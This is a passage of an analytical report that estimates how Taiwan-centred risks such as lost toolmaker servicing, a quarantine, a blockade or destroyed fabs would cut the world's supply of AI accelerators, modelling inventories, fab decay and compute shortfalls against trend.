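Company accounts give a rough idea of how much stock is ready to sell. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products in January 2026. If these were all B300s, and each cost Nvidia 30% of its $43,000 price (the same illustrative share as before), there would be about 680,000 of them, or 1.7 million H100e, compared with the 2.4 million H100e Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. But the inventory also includes networking equipment and gaming products, so the number of accelerators is probably much smaller.

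Relying on these accounts can double-count some chips and miss others. A chip that Nvidia has sold to a server manufacturer appears in that manufacturer's inventory, but Epoch AI already counts it as sold, so adding server manufacturers' inventories to total sales would count it twice. The unfinished products on Nvidia's balance sheet overlap with the six months of output, so adding those together would also double-count. Wafers that TSMC is still processing probably appear in TSMC's accounts and not in Nvidia's, so Nvidia's inventory alone would understate the pipeline.

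Stored HBM adds little by itself. Nvidia's stockpile, about two weeks' worth by the earlier estimate, would help if memory factories stopped but packaging continued. If packaging stopped, the memory would be useless until another company could package it with suitable dies.

### Why location decides what survives

Most of the stock is out of reach of a disaster in East Asia. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But the unfinished part of the pipeline is mainly in Taiwan. The table shows what would probably happen to each part in two shocks. The outcomes are inferences from where the work takes place, because companies don't publish the location of every batch.

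| Goods | Approximate amount | Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants destroyed | Taiwan's factories intact but exports blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in the fab | 3–4 months of output | Mostly lost | Usable if power and materials last |
| Finished wafers and unfinished packages | Up to 10 weeks of output | Mostly lost | Can be finished, but not shipped |
| Nvidia's stored HBM | About 2 weeks of its use | Survives outside Taiwan, but needs another packager | Useful only where packaging continues |
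| Finished accelerators, unsold | Probably less than 2 months of Nvidia's sales | Depends on the warehouse | Trapped if in Taiwan |
| Accelerators sold but not running | 3–6 months of sales | Mostly survives | Mostly available, except those in Taiwan |

The three cases below show how much this matters. In each, no new wafers start after mid-2026, and the totals ignore attrition:

- If an attack destroys all the unfinished goods in Taiwan, the world's total stays near 33 million H100e, or somewhat lower if servers awaiting shipment are also destroyed.
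- If a fire destroys the wafer fabs but the packaging plants keep working, ten weeks of finished wafers bring the total to about 39 million.
- If the plants can finish and ship six months of output, the total reaches about 49 million.

Counting every wafer in progress as available would give 49 million in all three cases. In a blockade, the total would depend on how many of the trapped chips the factories could finish before power or chemicals ran out. An early power cut could ruin the half-processed wafers even if the buildings were undamaged.

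Storing finished accelerators outside Taiwan would make the pipeline less vulnerable but would be expensive. A three-month reserve at the mid-2026 rate would leave 7–8 million H100e unused, and the chips would become less competitive every month. Companies already accumulate unused chips unintentionally when data centres run late. Moving finished chips out of Taiwan sooner would protect the same hardware and cost less than a deliberate reserve, but it would not protect unfinished chips.

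### Which bridge does each user need?

A company that runs one model for a stable number of customers mainly needs its existing accelerators to keep working, as does a government planning to maintain essential services through a crisis. In both cases, existing accelerators can bridge a cutoff for years. How many years depends on attrition, spare parts and whether the company or government can keep control of its machines.

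Few AI services are that stable. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A provider could keep every accelerator in service after a cutoff and still have to raise prices or limit use, because its existing hardware would stop meeting demand long before it wore out.

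The H100e measure may also understate the gap for these services. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times. The better memory of newer chips, which H100e leaves out, probably explains part of the difference. If agent capacity would otherwise have kept growing 4.6 times a year, a complete cutoff of new chips would leave the world with half the expected capacity after five and a half months and 22% after a year. Better software could make up some of the shortfall by letting existing chips do more.

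Falling behind the growth trend matters most to companies developing frontier models, because their compute has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later (90% interval: 1.25–2.19 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI had planned to quadruple its compute again over the following year but could not add any chips, it would have half the planned amount after six months and a quarter after a year.

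A developer might avoid this by renting or buying chips that others already have. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of running compute if the total was 16 million. If both had kept quadrupling their compute while the world's total stayed the same, they would have needed 73% of it after a year and all of it after 15 months. One developer could therefore keep growing at the same rate for a while by outbidding other users, but the whole industry couldn't, because this would only move accelerators from one company to another.

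## Cases of fabs cut off from tool servicing and spare parts

If a fab's buildings, power and staff survive but toolmakers can no longer send engineers and parts, the fab keeps producing for a while. The stock and flow calculations instead assumed that production ends on a single day. Each additional month of production matters, because one month of normal output at the mid-2026 rate was about 2.6 million H100e.

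No leading-edge fab has ever lost all its toolmakers, so no one knows whether one could run for six weeks or three years without their servicing and parts. The closest evidence comes from China, where American toolmakers left the advanced fabs in 2022 but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers stayed.

### Why an undamaged fab loses output

A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Lithography machines print the circuit pattern, etching tools carve it, deposition tools add thin films and inspection tools detect errors. A wafer returns to the same groups of machines many times, so the line stops if one whole group stops.

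Fabs can't keep these machines running by themselves. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes servicing as constant work, with the Dutch lithography company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron stationing full-time staff at fabs to calibrate tools, do preventive maintenance and swap parts. The tools also need gases, chemicals and their manufacturers' software.

A worn tool can spoil wafers long before it breaks down. Each new layer has to line up with the layers beneath it, and wear in the stage that carries the wafer worsens the alignment, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* explains. If the inspection tools have also drifted out of calibration, the fab may not notice the problem until it tests the finished dies. Wear can therefore reduce both the number of wafers a fab produces and the number of working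 dies on each.

The hardest machine to maintain is probably the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which only ASML makes and which TSMC needs for N5 and N3. Its light source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Tin gradually coats the mirror that collects the light, and the droplet generator wears out. Engineers typically have to replace both after months of use, though the interval depends on the model and workload. The laser, vacuum pumps and moving stages also need maintenance, and each scanner has over 100,000 parts.

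Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine a laser through lenses and have no tin to clean up. Immersion machines, the most advanced of them, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Even these need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and their lasers wear out and need replacing.

### Chinese and Russian fabs after 2022

In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and companies from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three big American toolmakers, began withdrawing their engineers on 12 October (Han and Ke, *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*). Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that the memory maker YMTC lost access to new tools and support for the ones it had. Chris McGuire, a former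 White House and State Department official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that American companies had stopped remote support as well as visits.

The fabs kept running, and SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre line, added capacity and improved its yield. McGuire attributes much of this to Dutch and Japanese companies, which kept selling SMIC South some tools and kept staff on site. YMTC also survived, and in 2026 it was still important enough for Congress to single it out in a new bill.

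The harm that the American withdrawal did to these fabs is much harder to measure. Neither SMIC nor YMTC publishes how many of its tools are working, and yields that rose could have risen faster with help from KLA, whose inspection tools find defects. SMIC's poor results at 5 nanometres don't isolate the effect of lost servicing either. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates of yields as low as 20% and costs 40–50% above TSMC's, but SMIC makes these chips without EUV. It has to expose critical layers several times on DUV machines, which would lower yields even with perfect servicing.

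The memory maker Fujian Jinhua had fared much worse than SMIC. It nearly went out of business after the United States restricted sales of American equipment to it in 2018, when it was still trying to get its first fab into production. A new fab needs its suppliers to install machines and make them work together, whereas SMIC already had working tools and years of experience with them.

Chinese fabs have also found ways around the official service channels. Tom's Hardware, summarising a Financial Times investigation, describes a trade in wafer stages, optical parts and sensors, some of them from dismantled machines outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed them as upgrades that ASML isn't allowed to perform, while ASML still did basic maintenance. Engineers who can replace a wafer stage to improve a machine can presumably also replace one that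 has worn out.

Stockpiling also helped. Dutch controls left a gap of about two years in which Chinese companies could buy many immersion machines, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that they bought close to 90 in 2024 alone. They bought them mainly to make more chips, but a large fleet of similar machines also provides spare capacity and, if necessary, spare parts.

Russia is a weaker comparison. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, has kept producing since the US sanctioned it in 2022, but its processes are mostly 90 nanometres and older, about the level McGuire thinks China could reach using only Chinese equipment. Used tools and parts for such old processes are far easier to find than anything for EUV, and it is unclear how much Mikron's output and yield suffered. Russian designers of more advanced processors relied on TSMC to make them and lost the whole foundry when TSMC stopped,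 so their troubles are not evidence of how a fab fares without servicing.

### Dutch licences and the MATCH Act

ASML's presence in Chinese fabs depends on governments. Fortune (2024) reported that the United States was pressing the Netherlands in April 2024 to end ASML's servicing there. That July, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed that the company had employees inside Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce. The Dutch government then considered letting ASML's licences for repairs and spare parts lapse at the end of the year. Evertiq, citing Bloomberg, said this could severely disrupt SMIC's 7- and 5-nanometre production. A full cutoff would have shown how well fabs run without servicing, but it didn't happen. In November 2025 McGuire testified that allied companies were still on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities.

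The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026, aims to make allies' controls on chipmaking equipment as strict as American ones. It covers fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT, according to the Office of Representative Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The bill's original text directed American officials to ask allies to require licences for servicing equipment at those fabs and to normally refuse applications. If allies didn't act within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies on the grounds that their machines use American technology.

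The servicing provision has since become weaker. Tom's Hardware reported that the sponsors softened the automatic denial in a draft of 16 April. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June keeps a presumption of denial for exports but seeks only a licence requirement for servicing. Under that wording, the Dutch government could require licences and keep granting them.

By July the bill was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). It still wasn't law on 8 December 2026, so Chinese fabs had still not been cut off from ASML. That day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill too broad and that Congress might put it off until the new year. The Dutch government was also lobbying against it.

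### Disabling machines remotely

A software command could disable a chipmaking machine faster than wear would. In 2024 Bloomberg reported (in an article carried by the Bangkok Post) that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk. Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed sources. Neither ASML nor TSMC has publicly explained how the mechanism works, whether it needs a live network connection, or how long reactivation would take.

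Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in a 2022 interview that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an attack would make its factories "non-operable". The reason he gave, as quoted by Hunter (2023) in *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*, was that TSMC relies on a real-time connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and engineering software. That dependence would also apply in a blockade, even if nobody used the kill switch that some people have read his remarks as hinting at.

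Disabling a fab's EUV machines would reduce the supply of accelerators almost as much as destroying the fab, for as long as the machines stayed disabled, because N5 and N3 wafers can't be made without them. It might be easier to reverse. An uncontrolled shutdown would be worse. A US congressional commission, quoted by Defense Priorities, concluded in 2021 that it would damage equipment and that repairs would take months or years. An orderly remote shutdown might avoid some of that damage, but many half-processed wafers would probably still be lost.

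### A simple decay model

The minimum formula from the component accounts also works inside a fab, with groups of tools in place of memory and packaging:

line output = the lowest value, across all tool types, of (working tools ÷ tools needed for full output), up to a limit of 100%

Suppose a fab starts with exactly as many tools as it needs, and one group of tools then shrinks by 5% every month while the other groups lose none. After a year, that group and the whole line are at 0.95¹² = 54% of their starting capacity. The 5% is illustrative, since no fab has published a real rate.

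Even this fab would process about 75% of its normal number of wafers over the year. At the mid-2026 rate, that would yield accelerators equal to about 23 million H100e if packaging and memory kept up, while a sudden cutoff of new wafers would yield none of them.

Spare parts and extra tools change the path in different ways. The table keeps the 5% loss rate.

| Help available | Output after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
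|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 20% more tools than needed | 88% | 65% | 35% |
| Spares that fix every failure for six months | 100% | 74% | 40% |
| Both of the above | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| Parts from dead tools fix half of all failures | 86% | 74% | 54% |

A stock of spare parts delays the decline in output until the stock runs out. Taking parts from broken machines slows the decline, so it helps less at first and more later. Extra tools give the fab about three and a half months before output starts to fall, but TSMC probably has few extra tools on its crowded N3 lines.

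As with memory and packaging, repairs raise a production line's output only if they reach the group of tools that limits it. That group might need a cheap pump rather than a scanner that costs several hundred million dollars.

Lower yield makes the loss worse. If worn tools also reduced the share of working dies from 70% to 55%, a line running at 54% of its usual wafer output would produce only 42% of its usual number of working chips.

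Giving AI customers priority would reduce the drop in accelerator production. Under the displacement rule from the wafer allocation data, a line running at 54% of its previous output could still make 90% of its previous AI wafers if AI had been using 60% of the line's wafers, by cutting production for phones and PCs. If AI had been using 86%, the line could make only 63% of its previous AI wafers.

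The model's weakest assumption is that tools fail at random. Some parts wear out on a schedule, which can make capacity fall abruptly in a way the model doesn't predict. Suppose each machine needs a service every six months that only the manufacturer can perform, and can't run past the due date. If the services are evenly staggered, a sixth of the original machines stop every month, and none are running after six months. With enough parts and trained people on hand for one more service each, the group runs at full capacity for six months and then shuts down over the next six.

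### Weeks, months or years?

McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep operating its DUV machines without ASML. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected tools to be inoperable within a year. The historian Chris Miller told Hunter that keeping Taiwan's fabs running without imported parts, gases, chemicals and maintenance would be "extraordinarily difficult", but he didn't say how long they would last. If a fab stopped within weeks, the cause would more likely be a chemical running out, a power failure or a remote command than worn-out tools.

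ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop running. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers would still be there after their employers left, probably on higher pay. Parts would be a bigger problem, but the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply lasers for DUV machines, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other components. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, which also implies a slower decline.

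These forecasts are closer than they sound, because under either one a fab could finish a good deal of the work already in progress. If "inoperable" means that less than 10% of the tools still work, a fab that becomes inoperable in one year loses about 17% of its remaining working tools each month and has 57% of them left after three months. A fab that becomes inoperable in three years loses about 6% a month and has 83% left after three months.

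The main disagreement is over whether any essential part lacks a substitute. If local engineers can repair or copy every part, the fab's output declines gradually and may even recover, but if they can't replace one part that every machine needs, output is more likely to drop suddenly, as in the scheduled-service example. Lasers for DUV machines come from at least two established suppliers, Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. A fab could get an EUV collector or droplet generator only from ASML.

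China's experience since 2022 can't show how fabs would fare if they lost all their toolmakers, mainly because the American withdrawal removed the tools that were easier to do without. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced production needs, but China has no good replacement for foreign lithography tools. ASML, which supplies those tools and is the most important of the toolmakers, stayed.

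The technology also differed. No Chinese fab runs EUV machines in production, so none has had to keep one running. Chinese companies buy used parts that come from older DUV machines around the world. UBS analysts expect China to make its own immersion machines in volume in two to five years, but they don't expect a viable Chinese alternative to EUV within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

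Many of the people making these forecasts also favor a particular policy. Supporters of tighter controls have reason to stress how much China needs ASML, and Chinese fabs have reason to hide their problems. Neither side has released data on machine failures that outsiders could check.

TSMC would have some advantages over SMIC because it has long experience running EUV machines and a large fleet to take parts from. It could close one line to keep another running, or move N5 scanners to N3. This might extend production by many months, but only until Taiwan ran out of usable collector mirrors.

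## Scenario studies of Taiwan: quarantine, blockade and destruction of fabs

A confrontation with China could stop the output of Taiwan's fabs overnight or barely affect it, depending on what China did. In a quarantine, Chinese law enforcement ships inspect some of the traffic to Taiwan. In a blockade, China's military closes the island to most or all traffic. In the worst case, fighting or sabotage destroys the fabs or disables them permanently.

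The difference between a quarantine and a blockade is partly legal. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not (transcript in *Report Launch*, 2025). China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could call almost any operation a quarantine.

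Researchers have studied a quarantine, a blockade and the destruction of fabs, but they modelled ships, electricity or GDP, and none estimated how many AI accelerators the world would lose. The accelerator and compute figures below are inferences from their results and the stock and flow formulas.

### What the world gets from Taiwan

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ widely. The Institute for Economics and Peace's website, Vision of Humanity, gives an older figure of 92% of the most advanced logic capacity. Bloomberg Economics used 62% in its 2026 estimates, based on 2024 capacity. The lower figure probably reflects a broader category that includes the processors Intel and Samsung make for themselves. Taiwan's share of accelerators is much closer to 100%, because TSMC makes the main dies for all the leading models and every N3 wafer still comes from Taiwan.

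The main exception is TSMC's first Arizona fab. It uses N4, a refined version of N5, so it can make dies for Nvidia's Blackwell but not for Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 or Amazon's Trainium3. In 2020, TSMC announced plans to make 20,000 wafers a month there. Assuming for illustration that the fab now runs at that rate, and that a million Blackwells need about 49,000 wafers, it could supply dies for about 400,000 Blackwells a month. That is 1 million H100e, or almost 40% of the world's output in mid-2026. The real figure is lower because Apple and AMD also use the fab.

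According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing in early 2026. It is unclear how much of the output still makes that trip, but TSMC's Arizona packaging plants are not yet running, so it is safest to assume that nearly all the accelerator dies do. Outside packagers offer less protection than their number suggests. ASE and SPIL have most of their plants in Taiwan, and Amkor does most of its advanced packaging in South Korea. Taiwan probably does more than 90% of CoWoS-type packaging.

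Server assembly is more spread out. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, and AMD's competing Helios system on the Taiwanese manufacturers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. But a Taiwanese company may build its servers in Mexico or Texas, so a count of Taiwanese suppliers overstates how much hardware a blockade would trap. Taiwan itself still exports a great deal of hardware. Voronoi, a data visualisation site and a weak source, puts American imports of Taiwan-made AI chips at $110 billion in the year to November 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2022.

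### Quarantine

CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (2024) presents two hypothetical quarantines, developed from tabletop exercises, private consultations and surveys of experts.

In the limited version, China announces new customs rules for ships bound for Taiwan and stations more than ten patrol vessels off Kaohsiung, the port that handled 57% of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. The crews search only one or two ships in a week before the operation winds down. In the full version, more than three dozen vessels surround the island for over two weeks, search at least one or two ships a day and seize several. Many shipping companies delay their cargoes, and trade falls noticeably.

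Neither version would stop accelerators from leaving, because they mostly travel by air. Output in mid-2026 was about 2.6 million H100e a month, or roughly a million of Nvidia's B300s. If each accelerator weighs 20 kilograms, including its share of the server, and a cargo plane carries 100 tonnes, seven flights a day could carry the world's output. If companies shipped only the bare packages, at an assumed kilogram each, ten flights a month would be enough. For comparison, the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, which had to deliver coal and food, averaged 680 flights a day.

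Fuel is a bigger weakness. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, and its largest terminal for liquefied natural gas is near Kaohsiung. Taiwan stores enough gas for about 12 days. If no gas tankers arrived during a two-week quarantine, it would run short for a couple of days and lose about a quarter of its electricity. The government could protect the fabs by rationing power to everyone else, so accelerator output would hardly change.

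The 2026 conflict in the Middle East exposed the same weakness. Zuhair warned in *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a ‘Black Swan’ For Chips* that Taiwan had only a few days' worth of gas and that Asia depended on the Middle East for helium, which fabs also use. But TSMC reported a record quarterly profit in October, so any disruption to its production was probably small.

A quarantine could do more harm if it covered air freight. CSIS mentions this option in an interactive version of its study but doesn't develop it. China could order cargo planes to land on the mainland for inspection. When it declared an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea in 2013, many airlines complied with its rules. *The Taiwan scenarios 1*, based on war games run by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a quarantine in which China's coast guard claims the right to block certain imports and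 exports. Such a rule could block accelerators while letting food and fuel through. If China held all accelerators for a month and then released them, the world's compute would fall to 92% of trend by the end of the month and recover almost at once.

### Blockade

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), by another team at CSIS, is the most detailed blockade study. It describes 26 war games set in 2028. In 21 of them, the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate and played through 20 weeks in one-week turns. In the other five, outside experts chose their own moves over three to five weeks. For each week, the team's models calculated which merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how their cargo affected electricity, industry and daily life.

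Chips enter only at the last step, and the models don't distinguish accelerators from any other chip. Cancian assumes that chip production can continue on three conditions:

- The fabs have priority for electricity and water.
- Planes can carry the finished chips out.
- Planes can bring in hazardous chemicals and gases, which takes either waivers for civilian aircraft or military flights.

Ships matter to the fabs mainly because they bring fuel. To see how long reserves alone would last, the team calculated what would happen if no ships got through at all:

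- In week 3, natural gas runs out and electricity falls to 73% of normal. Most manufacturing drops by half, but the fabs keep running.
- In week 9, coal runs out and electricity falls to 24%. Chip production stops.
- In week 21, oil runs out too. This makes little difference to the fabs, which have already closed.

The fabs last until week 9 only because the government in the model cuts electricity to other users first. When supply falls to 40% of normal, even the chip and electronics industry loses 44% of its power, and at 20% it has almost none. Singleton and Montgomery similarly found, according to Fox News, that a blockade could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks and force leaders to choose between powering hospitals and chipmakers. A real government might not favour the fabs for as long as the modelled one does, especially if nobody could export the chips.

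Eight weeks is probably too optimistic for other reasons. The team assumed that Taiwan's last nuclear plant would still be running, but it closed in May 2025, which cut generating capacity by 6%. In a variant based on Taiwan's plans to replace coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables, severe cuts begin in week 3 and nearly all industry stops in week 7. Bombing could also destroy fuel stocks. But two extra weeks of fuel and better rationing would delay severe cuts until week 12, and even then the fabs would keep half their output.

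If a blockade also closed the airports, the condition about chemicals would no longer hold. It is unclear how long the fabs' own stocks would last, and running out of a single gas could stop production even if there was still plenty of coal.

In most of the games, some ships got through. When China only boarded and seized ships, and Taiwan kept its forces close to home, 13% of merchant ships reached the island, and electricity fell below half of normal in week 9. When China used submarines and mines, it destroyed 40% of inbound ships despite Taiwan's best efforts. American convoys changed the outcome. In one game that CSIS presented at the launch, electricity fell to 35% of normal but recovered fully by week 20, though over a hundred merchant ships were lost. Under the model's rules, the fabs in that game would have lost at least half of their power before recovering.

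Convoys would also solve the export problem, since the same ships could carry accelerators on the way back. But the convoys drew both sides into heavier fighting. In two of the five games with free choices, the war reached its highest level, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. At that level China could also attack Taiwan's power grid, and electricity would not recover.

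Nobody knows how long a blockade would last, but Bloomberg Economics, which models a full year for simplicity, expects that a real one would end much sooner. China would have an economic reason to end it, because about $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to a CSIS study described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Stored accelerators can leave as soon as a blockade ends, but Bloomberg Economics estimates that idle fabs could need months to resume exports.

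### Why GDP losses don't translate into compute

Economists' estimates of what a blockade or war would cost the world appear in the press more often than figures from the war games. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would reduce world GDP by 5.3% in the first year, and that a war between the United States and China would reduce it by 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion.

Its calculation starts with the loss of Taiwan's chips, which removes 62% of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones. Output in the industries that use these chips falls by about the same percentages, so a blockade cuts output by 60% in advanced electronics and by 30% in cars and home electronics. The economists then add the effects on other industries, trade and financial markets.

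The 62% fall is for computers and electronics as a whole, a broad category that includes accelerators. Applying it to accelerators alone would greatly understate the effect of a cutoff. After a year, the world's compute would be at 61% of trend if accelerator output fell by 62%, but at 37% if output stopped.

The GDP estimates also disagree. Vision of Humanity puts the first-year loss from a blockade at 2.8% of world GDP, about half of Bloomberg's figure, but it puts Taiwan's own loss at nearly 40%, compared with Bloomberg's 12.5%. Neither set of estimates shows how many accelerators would be made.

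### Destruction of the fabs

In Bloomberg's war scenario, China opens with missile strikes. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial areas, so even precise strikes could damage fabs by accident. Cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Either side could also disable the fabs deliberately. One way would be to shut down their lithography machines remotely, which Dutch officials reportedly discussed with ASML.

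Capturing the fabs intact wouldn't maintain the supply of accelerators either. Defense Priorities argues that China would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers and that the United States and its allies could cut off the tools and materials. At best, the fabs' output would decline as their machines wore out, and their chips would probably go to Chinese buyers.

The loss would include most of the unfinished wafers and packages in Taiwan, so deliveries would stop almost at once. The two remaining sources would be China's own fabs, whose accelerators are far fewer and slower, and TSMC's Arizona fab, which would keep producing dies but have few places to package them.

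Those dies could become valuable once they could be packaged outside Taiwan. Suppose Amkor, Intel and TSMC's American plants together needed a year to build enough packaging lines for all of Arizona's output, and AI customers took every wafer. At the 20,000 wafers a month assumed earlier, the world would gain about 12 million H100e in the second year after the shock, adding 40% to the remaining installed stock. In this scenario, packaging capacity outside Taiwan is therefore worth much more than another wafer fab that depends on Taiwanese packaging.

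### From the scenarios to compute

While nothing is delivered, compute falls behind its trend by the cutoff formula, exp(−(*r* + *d*)*t*), with growth of 2.6 times a year and attrition of 4%. If deliveries resume after *R* years, the gap to trend from then on is:

gap(*t*) = *A* + (gap(*R*) − *A*) × exp(−(*r* + *d*)(*t* − *R*))

The gap approaches *A* in the long run, and *A* depends on how output recovers. If deliveries jump to where they would have been without the shock, *A* is 1 and the world eventually catches up. If they restart at their old level and then grow 2.6 times a year, *A* is 2.6 to the power of −*R*, and the world is permanently *R* years behind.

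For example, if the fabs are destroyed and deliveries resume after 20 months, compute will have fallen to 19% of trend by then. Four months later, it will be at 42% of trend if deliveries jump back to their old trend, but still at 19% if they restart at their level before the destruction. The second assumption is more realistic after destruction, because returning to the old trend at month 20 would require almost five times as many H100e a year as the lost factories were making.

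The table shows both assumptions as a range. It also assumes the following:

- Nothing leaves Taiwan during a blockade, and output elsewhere is zero unless the table says otherwise.
- The factories keep working for the first two months of a blockade. The goods they finish, about 5 million H100e, reach buyers when it ends.
- In a longer blockade, the fabs stop after those two months and need three months to restart once it is over.
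- If the half-finished wafers are ruined, the first new accelerators take another six months.

| Scenario | Duration | World output lost | Compute against trend after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine at sea | 2 weeks | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarantine that holds air freight | 1 month | None, but a month late | 97–100% | 95–100% | 93–100% |
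| Short blockade | 2 months | None, but two months late | 95–100% | 91–100% | 87–100% |
| Long blockade, wafers survive | 6 months | 100% for 7 months | 61% | 54–66% | 51–87% |
| Long blockade, wafers ruined | 6 months | 100% for 13 months | 61% | 43–44% | 32–69% |
| Year-long blockade, wafers ruined | 12 months | 100% for 19 months | 61% | 37% | 20–38% |
| Fabs destroyed, deliveries resume after 20 months | 20 months | 100% for 20 months | 61% | 37% | 19–42% |
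| Fabs destroyed, Arizona dies packaged after a year | Over 2 years | 100% for a year, then about 60% of the mid-2026 level | 61% | 37% | 19% |
| Fabs destroyed, no recovery | Over 2 years | 100% | 61% | 37% | 14% |

The six-month figures are the same in the last six rows because the world's compute supply falls behind at the same rate whatever stops deliveries. The end-of-blockade figures for the six-month and year-long blockades don't include the stored goods, which arrive just afterward.

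Fuel limits how long the fabs can keep running during a blockade. If they can run for two months, a two-month blockade mostly delays accelerators, while a six-month one eliminates at least seven months of output. If they had to stop after two weeks, fewer finished goods would be waiting when the blockade ended. In the case with a six-month blockade and ruined wafers, compute after a year would then be about 38% of trend instead of 43–44%.

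Saving the half-finished wafers would help even more, by 18 or 19 percentage points after two years. The fabs would have to shut down in an orderly way before their power failed, and probably while the government still hoped to keep them open. The wafers would also have to survive months in storage, and whether they could would depend on how far along they were.

These figures count accelerators delivered to buyers. The amount of compute in operation would start to fall behind three to six months later, and every gap would be smaller if growth was going to slow anyway.

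### How long would rebuilding take?

Estimates of the recovery time range from less than two years to 15 years, mostly because they describe different tasks. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, links to a report that estimated other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and to a more pessimistic discussion that predicted the world's microprocessor production would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The post doesn't explain the reasoning behind either number, and its author calls for proper modelling. The last column of the table is therefore an inference about what would have to be true for each estimate to hold.

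| Estimate | What it describes | What it seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 15–20 months | TSMC's additional N3 fab in Tainan | Peace, experienced staff and suppliers nearby |
| 20 months | Rivals catching up with TSMC | Rivals have working fabs and can get tools and engineers at once |
| 2–3 years | Building a new TSMC fab | TSMC itself is intact and its tools arrive on time |
| A decade | Comparable fabs outside Taiwan | Suppliers and skilled workers have to be replaced too |
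| 15 years | World microprocessor production | Damage spreads far beyond TSMC |

The figure of two to three years comes from C.C. Wei, quoted in Stratechery, and is for expansion by TSMC, the company that does it best. Wei added that TSMC's investment in 2026 would contribute almost nothing that year and only a little in 2027, with the main increase in 2028 and 2029. The estimate of a decade comes from Cancian, who mentions it in passing as a possibility and doesn't derive it.

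Twenty months is plausible for a rival such as Intel or Samsung, which already have advanced fabs and would only have to improve an existing process. But a rival that caught up in technology would still have to replace the lost volume, and accelerator designers would need two or three years to move their chips to another company's process. If the 20 months ended with the first wafers rather than the first deliveries, buyers would wait about six months more, and compute after two years would be at 14% of trend, the same as with no recovery.

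The rate at which toolmakers can build equipment would also limit how quickly destroyed fabs could be replaced. If, for illustration, Taiwan lost 200 EUV scanners and ASML could build 60 a year, replacing them would take more than three years even if no other chipmaker received any. Fabs in Arizona, South Korea and Japan would compete for the same machines, and ASML would have to build them without whatever parts it gets from the region.

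The fifteen-year estimate is hard to defend if only Taiwan's fabs are destroyed. Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona fab all make chips far better than any from the early 2000s, and that expertise would survive the loss of Taiwan's fabs. The estimate would make more sense after a war that also wrecked Korean and Japanese factories, or ended most trade in tools and chemicals.

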